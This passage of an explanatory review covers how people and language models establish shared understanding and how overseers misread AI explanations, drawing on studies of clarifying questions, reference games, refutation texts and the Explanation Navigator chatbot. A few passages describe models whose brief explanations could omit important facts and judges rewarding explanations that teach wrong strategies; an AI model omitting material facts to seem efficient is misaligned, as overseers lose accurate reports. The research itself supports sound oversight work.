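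Preference training, which teaches a model to write the kind of answer raters choose, seems to be part of the cause. In one set of ratings, 13.8 percent of the preferred answers contained a question, compared with 18.4 percent of the rejected ones. The longer the researchers trained a small open model on these ratings, the less its grounding acts coincided with people's. The model acknowledged people more often than before, but its timing matched the human supporters' less well.

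### What happens in real conversations

Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, studied logs of real conversations with ChatGPT and Bing Chat. For comparison, they used conversations in which a person played the assistant. GPT-4o-mini labelled each turn with acts from a longer list:

| Group | Act | Example or meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Advancing | Next turn | The user asks for a story and the assistant writes one. |
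| Advancing | Acknowledgement | "I understand. I will write you a story." |
| Advancing | Follow-up | "Can you make it longer?" |
| Disambiguating | Clarification | "Do you want a story, or a plan to write one?" |
| Disambiguating | Over-response | The assistant adds a plan nobody asked for. |
| Addressing | Repair | "I meant JavaScript, not Python." |
| Addressing | Reformulation | The user makes the same request in other words. |
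| Addressing | Restart | The user leaves and begins again with the same request. |

To check the method, three of the researchers labelled ten conversations from each source by hand. Measured against their labels, GPT-4o-mini scored 0.75 out of 1 on a measure that counts both wrong and missed labels. That is good enough to compare groups of conversations, though many individual labels must be wrong.

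Users of the AI assistants repaired a misunderstanding in 18 percent of their turns, compared with 3 percent when a person played the assistant. The AI assistants gave users more than they had asked for in 45 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for human assistants.

The study's best-known figure, that language models clarify a third as often as people, should be read with care because it compares AI assistants, which clarified in 2 percent of turns, with their own users, who clarified in 6 percent. People who played assistants also clarified in only 2 percent of turns. The contrast is clearer for follow-up questions. Users asked 15.6 times as many as the AI assistants did, but only 1.7 times as many as the human assistants. People brought different tasks to the three services, though, so the difference may not be due only to who was answering.

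Early trouble in a conversation predicted more trouble. In the ChatGPT logs, the chance that a conversation began with a repair or another addressing act was 12 percent. After one such turn, the chance of another on the next turn was 30 percent. For Bing Chat, the figures were 8 and 32 percent. A first misunderstanding may cause the later ones, but a hard request or a demanding user would produce the same pattern.

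Shaikh and colleagues then built a benchmark called RIFTS from 1,740 opening messages in the ChatGPT logs. They trained a small model to predict, from a user's message alone, what kind of act the user would make next, and kept messages for which its prediction was confident and correct. A language model passes the benchmark if it asks a clarifying question when the user is predicted to need to correct or disambiguate something, asks a follow-up question when the user is predicted to want to build on the answer, and asks neither when no grounding is needed.

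GPT-4o, o3-mini and three other models from OpenAI and Anthropic scored between 24 and 27 percent, below the 33 percent expected from guessing. They answered almost every message straight away. A model that always did so would score about 25 percent, since roughly a quarter of the messages need no question. On average, the models were right on 96 percent of those messages and 2 percent of the rest.

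Some of these failures are debatable. For instance, the correct reply to "What causes tailbone pain?" in RIFTS is a clarifying question, although many people would be happy with a list of common causes. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 54 percent when a forecaster's output specified which kind of question to ask. But the researchers had selected the test messages with forecasters of the same design, so part of that gain may only reflect agreement between similar forecasters.

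### Newer models ask, but use the answers poorly

The RIFTS scores cover models only up to early 2025. *When Seeing Is Not Enough* (Wang and Rambow, 2026) tested eight newer ones, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on a task where asking questions is plainly useful. Each model had to pick out pictures of dogs, baskets or tangrams from a partner's description. The partner was GPT-5.4, working from descriptions that people had given one another in earlier experiments.

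The researchers varied how much the model learned at the start. It received a full description with no chance to ask questions, a full description with optional questions, a single vague detail, or nothing. In the last case, it had to find the picture by asking questions that the partner could answer only with "yes", "no" or "unclear".

All eight models asked questions when they received only a vague detail, so they can recognise an obvious gap. Questions could also help them refine or correct their reading of a description. They did worst when they began with nothing, even though they asked the most questions then. They seem to be worse at choosing questions that narrow down the options and combining the answers than at noticing that something is missing.

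At their best, Gemini 3.1 Pro came within 7 percentage points of the human score and GPT-5.5 fell 25 points short. The comparison is rough because the human pairs talked freely instead of following one of the four formats. The models were also often overconfident. An overseer who treats a model's confidence as a sign that it has understood will sometimes move on too early.

### Answering questions makes people check less

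By late 2026, several commercial assistants had begun to ask clarifying questions before answering. This should improve the answers, but it may also change how people read them. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng et al., 2026) tested this in an experiment with 180 people.

Each participant asked an AI assistant for help with three everyday decisions, such as choosing earbuds or renting a flat. Each decision had three parts, and each part combined a fixed requirement with an open preference. For example, someone buying a smart lock needed it installed within a week but could choose whether to fit it themselves. Half of the participants got an answer immediately, while the other half first answered two questions about their preferences, which covered two of the three parts.

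The answers came from paragraphs the researchers had prepared in advance. Each participant got one answer that met every requirement and two that each broke one requirement. Where the assistant had asked a question, its answer always respected the stated preference. A participant who wanted to fit the lock might therefore get a suitable lock that would take two weeks to arrive. The requirements stayed on the screen, so anyone could find the mistake by comparing the answer with them.

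| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reading the answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Correct answers accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty answers accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Faulty answers whose mistake the participant named | 38% | 30% |
| "The assistant understood" what mattered (out of 7) | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Felt a need to double-check (out of 7) | 5.7 | 5.1 |

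All these differences were statistically significant except the one for naming the mistake. General trust in the assistant hardly differed between the groups, so people seem to have become less wary of the particular answer without changing their opinion of the assistant.

Without questions, people accepted correct answers 22 percentage points more often than faulty ones, and with questions the gap was 24 points, so the table does not show that the questions made people worse at telling good answers from bad ones. People became more willing to accept both correct and faulty answers. Some of that was reasonable, because the answers now fitted their preferences. Requests for changes based on taste fell from 19 to 11 percent.

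More worryingly, among people who had answered questions, 60 percent accepted a faulty answer when the mistake was in a part the assistant had asked about, compared with 43 percent when it was in the remaining part. They named the mistake 23 percent of the time in the first case and 37 percent in the second. Clark and Brennan's account of grounding suggests why. The exchange about fitting the lock gives people good evidence that the assistant has understood that preference, so they may treat the whole subject of installation as settled, but not the delivery date, which the exchange didn't cover.

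Zheng and colleagues acknowledge another explanation, that people may have read more leniently because they liked what they saw. Paragraphs on the topics the assistant had asked about matched the participant's own choice, while the remaining paragraph followed an option picked at random. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need a group who received equally personal answers without being asked any questions, perhaps based on preferences they had stated earlier. Familiarity could also explain some of the faster reading, because these participants had already thought about two of the three parts and the reading times don't include that earlier thinking.

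The decisions were imaginary, and everyone who finished and passed the attention checks received the bonus, so missing a mistake had no consequences for participants. Still, the same thing could easily happen in oversight. An engineer who answers a model's question about whether to explain a fault briefly or in detail gives it useful information, but may then read the explanation less critically, even though the question had nothing to do with whether the explanation was true.

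### Settling on names for pictures

A clarifying question is a single exchange, but repeated reference games, modelled on the tangram experiments, show whether partners build on what they have already said. Human pairs do this when they agree on what to call each picture, forming "conceptual pacts".

In *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) paired people and GPT-5.2 in every combination. Over four rounds, the director described 12 baskets and the matcher picked them out from 16, and both could type as much as they liked. Pairs of people improved from 80 percent correct to over 90 percent while using fewer words. When GPT-5.2 directed a human matcher, accuracy began at 85 percent, then fell by an average of 15 points a round. When a person directed GPT-5.2, accuracy began lower than in any other combination and did not improve.

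Some human matchers asked GPT-5.2 to clarify, but this didn't help and they gave up. GPT-5.2 also sometimes lost track of the baskets after the first round and described them in the wrong order, which would ruin anyone's score. The researchers had turned off its reasoning so it would reply quickly. In a few extra games between two copies of GPT-5.2 with reasoning on, last-round accuracy was 92 to 100 percent, compared with 77 percent with reasoning off.

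Lack of reasoning cannot be the whole explanation, because pairs of a person and a model also did badly in *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (Jones, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026), where GPT-5 did use reasoning, though only at a low level. Partners took turns describing ten tangram figures, each of which came up five times, and both saw the right answer after every guess. The human participants did not know whether their partner was a person.

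| Partners | Correct at the start | Correct at the end | Words per description at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% | 93% | 6 |
| A person and GPT-5 | 54% | 70% | 30 |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% | 99% | 56 |

Two copies of GPT-5 began almost as badly as the mixed pairs, so their shared starting ideas alone don't explain their success. They learned from the game faster than people did, but they learned something different. Most human descriptions compared the figure with something familiar, such as a dancer, while GPT-5 mostly listed triangles and angles. When GPT-5 directed a person, it was no more likely to reuse its earlier wording if that wording had worked than if it had failed.

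Jones and colleagues then told GPT-5 to use comparisons and to shorten its descriptions as the game went on. Its messages became as short as people's, it began to reuse wording that had worked, and 59 percent of its partners took it for a person. Accuracy improved slightly but stayed well below that of human pairs. The gap suggests that the model and its partner see different things in the same figure, so a short label that is obvious to one is obscure to the other. An overseer may therefore find it harder to judge how well they and a model understand each other when the model sounds like a person.

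### A control for shared history

When two partners use the same words for the same picture, they may have agreed on them, or they may both have chosen the words that anyone like them would choose. Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*, found a way to tell these apart. They had 45 pairs of GPT-5 agents play a tangram game and compared them with 42 human pairs who had played it before. They then constructed artificial pairs:

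1. Take a round in which one pair describes a particular figure.
2. Find a round from another pair that describes the same figure, at about the same point in their session, with a similar number of turns and, where possible, the same outcome.
3. Treat speakers from the two rounds as if they had been partners. Both have met the figure before, but not together.
4. Measure how often they use the same expressions, and compare this with real partners.

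The measure is

shared ratio = turns containing at least one shared expression / all turns

where near-equivalents such as "angular piece" and "angular shape" count as the same expression. If wording depends on what two partners have been through together, the ratio should be higher for real pairs.

Among people, about one turn in five contained a shared expression in real pairs, and hardly any did in artificial ones. One pair might call a figure "the batman", which would mean little to a stranger. For GPT-5, the average was 0.979 in real pairs and 0.982 in artificial ones, so its agents used much the same words with a partner as they would have with anyone.

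The agents still identified 95 percent of the figures, by describing each one exhaustively every time. Late in a session, people used about 30 percent as many content words as at the start, while the agents used about 90 percent as many. The agents also made more mistakes as the game went on, when a record of what had worked should have been most useful.

The control is good, but it has less power for the agents than for people. The agents' turns were about eight times as long, so almost any two would share some expression, and the ratio was already too close to 1 for a partner to raise it. All the agents also saw boards from the same human session, and they met each figure only 1.7 times on average, compared with 3.9 for people. The result therefore shows that shared wording is no evidence of a pact between these agents. The stronger evidence that they formed no pact is that their descriptions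 hardly got shorter.

A high score can hide a lack of common ground in other ways. In *Measuring How (Not Just Whether) VLMs Build Common Ground* (Imai, İnan and colleagues, 2025), pairs of models had to work out which photographs they both had. GPT-4.1 scored 15.0 out of 18, close to the human average of 16.6. But it often copied its partner's guesses, which raised its score when the same answers happened to be right for both players.

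### Training models to form conventions

People shorten their descriptions partly because talking takes effort. A model has no such reason to be brief unless its training supplies one. Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, supplied one by having a speaker model and a listener model play 20-turn games with four pictures. At each turn, the speaker wrote four descriptions of the target and the listener guessed from each. The training then favoured

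u* = the shortest description from which the listener guessed correctly

over every description that was longer than u* or led to a wrong guess. The researchers used no examples of people shortening their descriptions.

The trained speaker, based on Google's Gemma 3, then played with human listeners. Over a game, its messages about photographs became 41 percent shorter and its listeners' success rose by about 15 percent. For tangrams, messages became 29 percent shorter and success rose by 27 percent. The model reused its earlier words and dropped details that were no longer needed, much as people do.

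Both parts of the rule mattered. A model listener's accuracy was close to chance when the speaker was trained only to be brief. Training the speaker only to succeed made its messages grow 7 percent longer over a game. Yet human listeners were more accurate with the speaker trained only to succeed than with the one trained on both, though they took longer to respond. An overseer who has to get a decision right might therefore prefer the longer messages.

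*Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation* (Hua, Wang and Artzi, 2025) trained two small models on examples written by people. The researchers searched 2,000 television scripts for things that characters mentioned at length and later referred to more briefly. They trained the models to prefer the full version for the first mention and the brief one for later mentions. They also taught the models to mark a repeated mention with a special token before writing it.

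In a word game with a model as the listener, the trained Gemma shortened its clues from 42 to 31 characters over six rounds, and the trained Llama from 48 to 42. The listener became more accurate as the clues got shorter. People got down to 17 characters, but that figure excludes the 35.5 percent of participants who kept changing their descriptions, many of whom seem to have thought the rules required it.

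A second test, closer to explanation, had the models answer questions about public services, such as social security, using a document and the conversation so far. When referring to something already mentioned, the trained Gemma was more concise than the original model in 121 cases and less concise in 45. The judge, GPT-4o, compared only how concise the references were, so the test did not measure whether readers understood the answers any better.

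### From shared names to shared expectations

A listener in a reference game only needs to pick the right tangram, but an overseer has to apply an explanation to cases that nobody has described yet. Suppose a hospital manager and a language model discuss the pneumonia system until they both use "the low-risk group" for the same patients. The manager could then pass any reference game by picking those patients out of a list, but still wrongly believe that the asthma patients among them can safely go home.

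None of these reference games had people predict what an AI system would do next. Participants in Zheng and colleagues' experiment did judge an assistant's work, as overseers do, but they could find the mistakes without knowing how the assistant had reached its answer. The logs and games are better evidence about the more basic problem of agreeing on what words refer to. If a person and a model struggle to agree on which basket they are discussing, an overseer can hardly assume that both use "risk" in the same sense.

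Training for brevity could do harm if developers applied it to explanations and chose the wrong test of success. Vaduguru and colleagues warn that a model trained to communicate efficiently might recommend a product while omitting something important about it. Their rule removes whatever the listener does not need to choose correctly. If choosing correctly meant identifying the low-risk patients, the rule would remove the fact about intensive care, because the manager can identify those patients without it. The rule would keep that fact only if success meant correctly predicting what would happen to an asthma patient who was sent home.

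## Do overseers notice a misreading, and what corrects it?

The manager who thinks the low-risk patients can go home could find the mistake by asking how the hospital had treated them. But people ask such questions only when they suspect they have misunderstood something, and people who misread an explanation usually feel that they have understood it.

### Feeling informed

Psychologists use the term *illusion of explanatory depth* for people's tendency to think they understand how something works more deeply than they do. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil demonstrated it in 2002. Their procedure, as *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes it, had five steps:

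1. Participants learned to rate understanding on a seven-point scale, using examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
2. They rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as zippers and can openers.
3. They wrote a step-by-step explanation of how four of the items work.
4. They answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, then read an expert's explanation of it.
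5. They rated their understanding again.

People rated their understanding of a topic lower after explaining it in writing than before. They had overrated their understanding of causal mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts (such as national capitals), film plots, or procedures (such as cooking pasta). Explanations of AI systems are mostly about mechanisms, so overseers may overrate how well they understand them.

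Writing out an explanation might make an overseer more modest about their understanding, but it may not reveal which belief is wrong. Meyers et al. (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, found that people lower their ratings of their own understanding even after explaining an unrelated phenomenon, so the drop does not have to come from discovering a particular gap. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that AI could make people overestimate their understanding even more, because they may feel they already know whatever they could easily look up or ask an AI.

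Studies of AI explanations often ask people whether they understand, without testing whether they do. In August 2026, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel showed 128 people seven charts explaining AI predictions on subjects such as credit risk and faulty circuit boards (*Can AI Help Explain AI?*, 2026). Everyone saw each chart twice, once without commentary and once with commentary by GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. The commentary covered the type of chart, how to read it and what it showed in this case.

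With the commentary, average agreement with the statement "I understand how the model works" rose from 3.61 to 3.96 on a five-point scale, and trust in the prediction rose from 3.76 to 4.01. Both increases were statistically significant, and they were largest among people who seldom used explanation tools. But the study did not test understanding. Truss and colleagues acknowledge that a logical-sounding text may have created only an "illusion" of understanding, and they recommend comprehension checks where mistakes would have serious consequences.

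Two details of the study make that possibility hard to dismiss. The researchers had told GPT-5.6 Sol to mention any relevant improvements in accuracy, and its commentary on the circuit board cited an increase in inspectors' accuracy from 88.6 to 96.3 percent due to such charts. That gives readers a reason to trust the system even if they don't understand the chart. People also spent only about 5 percent longer on the pages with commentary, a difference that could be due to chance, although those pages had six extra paragraphs. They may have spent less time puzzling over the chart, or they may have skimmed the text and felt reassured by it.

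### Explanations that only the judges liked

Developers could avoid relying on readers' feelings by having language models judge the explanations. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, checked whether explanations that such judges prefer actually teach people anything. The lesson was how to find a fault in an electrical circuit with as few tests as possible. The best first test splits the possible faults into two equal halves, and the researchers scored people's choices by the information a test would provide:

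information = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

where p is the share of possible faults in the smaller group. With eight possible faults, a test that separates four from four provides 1 bit of information. A test that separates one from seven provides only 0.54.

One program learned the strategy from examples, and several language models turned it into plain English. Three models from early 2025 scored these explanations higher than ones a single language model had written directly from the program. In two other subjects, they also scored explanations made this way higher than hand-written templates that had helped people learn in earlier studies.

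The human trial had 144 participants. Forty studied practice problems with feedback, 62 also received the machine-written explanations, and 42 received short explanations by experts instead. All participants then chose the first test in 15 new problems about circuits, water pipes and searching an ordered list. The three groups did not differ significantly on any of these subjects. Groups of this size could miss a modest benefit, but no obvious benefit appeared despite the judges' high scores.

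Ai and colleagues also looked at only the 56 people who had done best on their first problem. In this group, those given the experts' explanations did better on circuits than those given either alternative. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so the result is only exploratory. They suspect that the machine-written explanations were too long for the difficulty of the task, a fault the judges did not penalise.

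For one of the three lessons, the judges also gave high scores to other explanations that ignored the circuit's structure. This flaw was worse than length because these explanations would have taught people the wrong strategy. The researchers found it only because they checked the best-rated texts themselves.

### Confidence in a misreading

*Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Xuan, Small and colleagues, 2023) tested for particular misreadings, which neither of the previous two studies did. It used 200 people and four kinds of explanation, including charts of which facts had mattered most. For each explanation, participants judged one statement that it supported and another that it left open. The systems were simple enough to read directly, so every explanation was faithful and any false conclusion had to come from the reader.

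People found it easier to recognise what an explanation supported than what it left open. They most often read too much into the explanations they understood best. When an explanation supported a statement, people who judged it correctly were more confident than those who misjudged it, but when the explanation left the statement open, those who misjudged it were more confident.

Overseers cannot find their own misreadings by looking for conclusions they feel unsure about. An explanation can also mislead many readers even when they do well on an ordinary comprehension test, which covers only what the explanation shows.

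### Three explanations of one credit score

Three years later, some of the same researchers investigated how these misreadings arise and how to correct them. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, trained a small neural network to score applications for a higher credit card limit from 0 to 100, based on six factors such as the percentage of payments made on time. Applicants needed a score of 50. One applicant, called Alex, scored 31, and the researchers explained this score in three ways:

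- *Feature importance* compares Alex with an average applicant and shows how many points each factor added or subtracted. In symbols, score = baseline + c₁ + … + c₆, where each c is one factor's contribution.
- A *counterfactual explanation* gives the smallest set of changes that would have brought Alex's score up to 50.
- An *individual conditional expectation* (ICE) curve shows what the score would be if one factor took other values while the rest stayed the same. If f is the system and x₁ to x₆ are Alex's details, the curve for the first factor plots f(v, x₂, …, x₆) for each possible value v.

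All three can be accurate and still seem to disagree. Suppose the baseline is 48. Alex has used an unusually high share of the available credit, which subtracts 11 points, and the other factors together subtract 6. Alex's rate of on-time payments is average, so it contributes nothing. But the score is very sensitive to that rate, and raising the rate from 90 to 98 percent would bring Alex's score to 50.

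In this invented case, the counterfactual explanation names on-time payments, and their ICE curve is the steepest of the six, but the feature importance chart shows them having no effect. The largest negative contribution in that chart comes from credit used. Someone who concludes from this that Alex should use more credit has the direction wrong, because using even more would lower the score.

### Inventing how a chart works

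Xuan and colleagues interviewed nine people who had applied for a credit card but had no training in machine learning. They showed each person Alex's three explanations one at a time and asked four questions about each, to be answered using only that explanation. None of the explanations contained enough information to answer all four. The table shows how many of the nine people still inferred an answer that the explanation did not support.

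| Question | Feature importance | Counterfactual | ICE curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which three factors affected the score most? | Answerable | 7 | 9 |
| Did this factor raise or lower the score? | Answerable | 4 | 6 |
| Would increasing this factor raise or lower the score? | 4 | 1 | Answerable |
| What could Alex change to score 50? | 3 | Answerable | Answerable |

People generally understood what each explanation showed. When an explanation did not contain the answer, they rarely said so and instead assumed something about how it worked. One person saw that three factors had contributed negatively and inferred that "their values were low and we need to increase them". Another picked on-time payments as the most important factor because it "has the steepest curve". Seven people assumed the factors in the counterfactual explanation had mattered most to the original score. All nine also expected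 the ICE curves for Alex to hold for other applicants.

These assumptions were sensible, because the steepest line in many everyday charts does show the most important thing. The interviewees were guessing how a chart worked, whereas readers in the saliency-map experiments projected their own reasons onto the system.

Xuan and colleagues call such explanations *leaky*, a term borrowed from software engineering. Leaving out how an explanation was made keeps it simple, but readers need some of that information to tell which questions it can answer. Whether a chart is leaky therefore depends on the question. The asthma graph was adequate for the insurer but not for the admitting doctor.

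The researchers may themselves have missed a misreading. All nine people worked out what Alex could change by adding up the effects from several ICE curves, and the researchers counted this as a supported answer. But each curve shows the effect of changing one factor while the others stay fixed. If two changes would each add ten points alone, making both might add 20, 12 or even fewer than ten, because one factor's effect in a neural network can depend on the others. The later trial avoided this problem by asking about a single change.

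### More information did not correct them

People kept guessing even when the information they needed was available. When the researchers next put all three explanations on one screen, so that every question had an answer somewhere, participants tended to pick the explanation they liked best and use it for everything. They treated the other explanations as confirmation when those seemed to agree with it, and ignored them otherwise. One person said the feature importance chart "doesn't make sense to me" and kept using the ICE curves to judge importance.

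In one case, a second explanation reinforced a misreading instead of correcting it. A participant had guessed the most important factors from the ICE curves, then found a similar ranking in the feature importance chart and took this as proof that ICE curves show importance. The conclusion about Alex may well have been right, but the method was wrong and would fail for any applicant whose steepest curve belonged to an unimportant factor. Extra information can correct a false conclusion, but here the similar rankings gave the participant no reason to doubt the method.

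In the last part of the interview, participants asked a chatbot questions, and it found the right explanation for each one. This made information easier to find, but participants often kept their old assumptions. After reading about feature importance, one person still believed that the factors in a counterfactual explanation must be the important ones. Another insisted on using the ICE curves to rank the factors, because they showed both Alex's current position and the effect of changes. The chatbot had answered their questions but had not told them that their first explanation could not answer those questions.

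The paper illustrates these failures with quotations but does not report how many people changed their minds. Participants also had to defend their answers before seeing anything more, which may have made them reluctant to change their minds. An overseer who saw all three explanations at once might do better. Still, the interviews cast doubt on whether adding charts to a dashboard is enough to correct a misreading.

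### Refuting a belief before replacing it

Science teachers have the same problem. Pupils who arrive with a wrong explanation of why seasons change can read a correct one and keep their own, because nothing in the text shows that the two conflict. A *refutation text* states the common mistake, says that it is wrong, and then gives the correct account. For the asthma graph, it might read: "You may think this graph shows that asthma protects people from pneumonia. It does not. Hospitals sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment saved many of them." An ordinary text would contain only the part about intensive care.

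One theory of why refutations help is that people must become dissatisfied with an idea before they give it up, and a refutation makes them dissatisfied. Another is that people can't erase an old belief from memory, but reading the mistake and the correction close together brings both to mind at once, so they may rely on the correction instead when the subject comes up again.

Danielson, Jacobson and colleagues (2024), in *The effectiveness of refutation text in confronting scientific misconceptions*, combined 76 studies with 10,265 participants. Refutation texts left readers with more accurate beliefs than other texts did, by 0.37 standard deviations, so the average reader of a refutation text did better than about 64 percent of the comparison group. The researchers found little sign that unpublished failures had inflated the result.

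Refutations help on average, but the effect of any one text is hard to predict. Danielson and colleagues estimate that the effect in a new study could range from −0.53 to 1.26, so some refutations may do nothing or backfire. They tested 26 possible reasons for the variation, including the topic and style of the text, and none explained it.

How long a correction lasts also matters. In *Overcoming Science Misconceptions* (2025), Mason and Geller had 95 students judge six common misconceptions, read a text about each one, and judge them again immediately afterward and two weeks later. Each text had two versions, nearly identical except that one included a refutation. Each student read the refutation version for three misconceptions and the ordinary version for the other three.

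| Share of misconceptions that students accepted | Before reading | Immediately after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refutation text | 61% | 21% | 29% |
| Ordinary text | 66% | 40% | 45% |

Four-fifths of the improvement from the refutations remained after two weeks. Students who had held a misconception were more likely to give it up if the text surprised them. Each extra point on a five-point scale of surprise was associated with almost three times the odds of changing their mind immediately. Finding the text confusing made no detectable difference. Surprise also helped the readers of the asthma rule, who questioned it because it sounded wrong. A refutation may work partly by surprising readers who would otherwise have noticed nothing odd.

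### The Explanation Navigator

Xuan and colleagues used this research to redesign their chatbot, which they call the Explanation Navigator. It keeps the original explanation on the screen and handles each question in four steps:

1. Work out what the person wants to know.
2. Check whether the explanation on the screen can answer that.
3. If it cannot, say so and give the reason.
4. Show another explanation that can answer the question, and say why it is suitable.

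Suppose someone looking at an ICE curve asks which factor matters most. The Navigator replies that the curve cannot rank the factors because it varies one and holds the rest still, and then shows the feature importance chart. This gives the person both a refutation of the misreading and a replacement for it. Xuan and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Rich and co-workers, which found that people revise misconceptions more successfully when they receive both together than when they are only told they are wrong.

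A language model, GPT-5.1, interprets the questions and writes the replies, but ordinary software calculates the charts, which reduces the risk of invented figures. To check which questions an explanation can be used to answer, the model consults a list the researchers wrote. The list describes each explanation's purpose, how it works and which conclusions people should not draw from it, including misreadings from the interviews.

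### A trial with 316 people

The researchers then tested the Navigator online. They gave each participant either feature importance charts or ICE curves, and randomly assigned them to one of three conditions. One group saw the explanation with a short note on what it showed. A second group could also ask a restricted chatbot, which explained when and why the explanation could not answer a question but did not offer a different explanation. The third group used the full Navigator. Each combination of explanation type and condition had 51 to 54 people.

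Participants first studied explanations for two sample applicants. Those with a chatbot had to ask it at least five questions about each. Everyone then answered ten questions about two new applicants without the chatbot. Every question included the option "cannot tell from this explanation", which was the correct answer to six of the ten.

| | Explanation only | Told its limits | Told its limits and shown another explanation |
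|---|---|---|---|
| Feature importance: unanswerable questions recognised | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| ICE curves: unanswerable questions recognised | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |
| Feature importance: answerable questions correct | 67.6% | 79.2% | 80.4% |

Without a chatbot, people recognised the unanswerable questions about feature importance about as often as they would have by guessing, and they did worse than guessing with ICE curves. The short note was evidently not enough, since people who know what a chart is for may still not know what it leaves out. People did considerably better when they were told about these limits, and better still when they also saw an explanation that answered the question. All of these improvements were statistically significant.

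The chatbots seem to have made people better at telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones, rather than just more cautious. Someone who chose "cannot tell" every time would recognise all six unanswerable questions, but caution alone would have lowered scores on the answerable questions, and those scores rose (bottom row of the table). People with ICE curves also did about 13 points better on answerable questions with the Navigator than without a chatbot.

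The paper's combined scores don't match its table. The paper reports that people with feature importance charts got 49.3 percent of all ten questions right without a chatbot and 76.0 percent with the Navigator. The table's rates for the four answerable and six unanswerable questions would give 44.3 and 71.6 percent. The improvement is about 27 points either way, so the error does not affect the main result.

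People who had used the Navigator were far better at recognising the explanations' limits than people who had seen the explanations alone, but they did not find the explanations significantly easier to understand. Truss and colleagues, by contrast, found that commentary changed how much people felt they understood, but did not show that they understood more. A developer who chose between designs by asking users how easy the explanations were to understand could therefore overlook the Navigator.

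For feature importance, participants who were told only about the explanation's limits rated it as less detailed than people who saw the same chart without a chatbot. People who also saw a second explanation rated the first one higher than those who heard only about its limits, and they found the chatbot more useful. A company that disclosed only the limits of its explanations might therefore make them look worse than a competitor's.

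### How much of the gain came from the correction

The comparison with people who had no chatbot probably overstates the benefit of the correction itself. Both chatbot groups read that their goal was to find out what the explanation could and could not show. They also received sample questions, one of which was whether a higher rate of on-time payments would raise the applicant's score. The final test included the same kind of question about the number of loans, so these groups had practice and a hint about what to look for. They also spent about 16 minutes on the study, compared with ten for the others.

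The comparison between the two chatbots is fairer. Both groups had the same instructions and asked about the same number of questions, averaging 11.4 with the restricted chatbot and 12.1 with the Navigator. The Navigator group spent only about a minute longer with its chatbot. So the second explanation probably accounts for most of the extra 16 points with feature importance and 26 points with ICE curves.

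The trial cannot show whether disclosing the limits was necessary, because no group received the second explanation without the disclosure. Xuan and colleagues left this group out because the first chatbot had failed to correct people reliably in the interviews. That is weak evidence for dropping the comparison, since it came from nine people who had spent much of an interview defending their answers. Seeing two charts that answer different questions might have taught some participants the difference without further comment.

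Nobody took a test before using the chatbot, either, so the results show that people who used the Navigator later made fewer misreadings, but not that any of them gave up a misreading they already had. Some may have learned the chart's limits before they had time to misread it. Researchers who study refutation treat preventing a mistake and correcting one as different tasks, and the interviews suggest that correction is harder.

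The test also came immediately after the practice. The students who read about science misconceptions kept most of their improvement for two weeks, but they were remembering facts about the world. An overseer has to remember what a type of chart can show and apply that knowledge to a new case, perhaps months later.

A person who answers "cannot tell" avoids a false belief but still does not know the correct answer. In the final test, participants saw only the original type of explanation, so the trial did not measure whether they could find the answer using the second type.

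### Misreadings that nobody has listed

All these results come from one task, credit scoring, and mostly from people who know little about AI. The data scientists trusted scrambled charts, so specialists also need help, but they may make different mistakes. The Navigator would need a list of those mistakes as well.

The trial could not test how the Navigator handles unexpected misreadings, because it tested people on the same kinds of mistake that the researchers had already found in the interviews and added to the list. Someone would have to repeat this work for each new type of explanation. Even with a good list, the chatbot can misunderstand the question. The researchers checked 100 questions to the Navigator by hand and found that GPT-5.1 had chosen the right tool for 83.

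The method also depends on people asking questions. The trial required them to, and a language model classified 77.5 percent of their questions as unanswerable from the explanation on the screen. Such questions are useful because they often reveal what the person assumes about the chart. But in the earlier experiment, people who misread an explanation were more confident than people who saw its limits, so the overseers who most need correcting may be the least likely to ask. A system could instead question the overseer, for instance about what they expect to happen to an asthma patient who goes home. Its questions would need to test the overseer's conclusions, since answering questions about preferences made people check an assistant's work less carefully.

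The Navigator may be unable to find an explanation that answers the overseer's question. Suppose the hospital manager in the pneumonia example asks whether asthma patients can safely go home. With the right entry in its list, the Navigator could reply that the graph describes patients who received intensive care and cannot answer the question, then look for an explanation that can. But if hospitals sent nearly all their asthma patients to intensive care, the records contain hardly any who went without it, and no chart of the model's calculations can supply the missing data. The Navigator could then only tell the manager about the graph's limits, and people in the trial who were told only about limits still failed to recognise half to two-thirds of the unanswerable questions.
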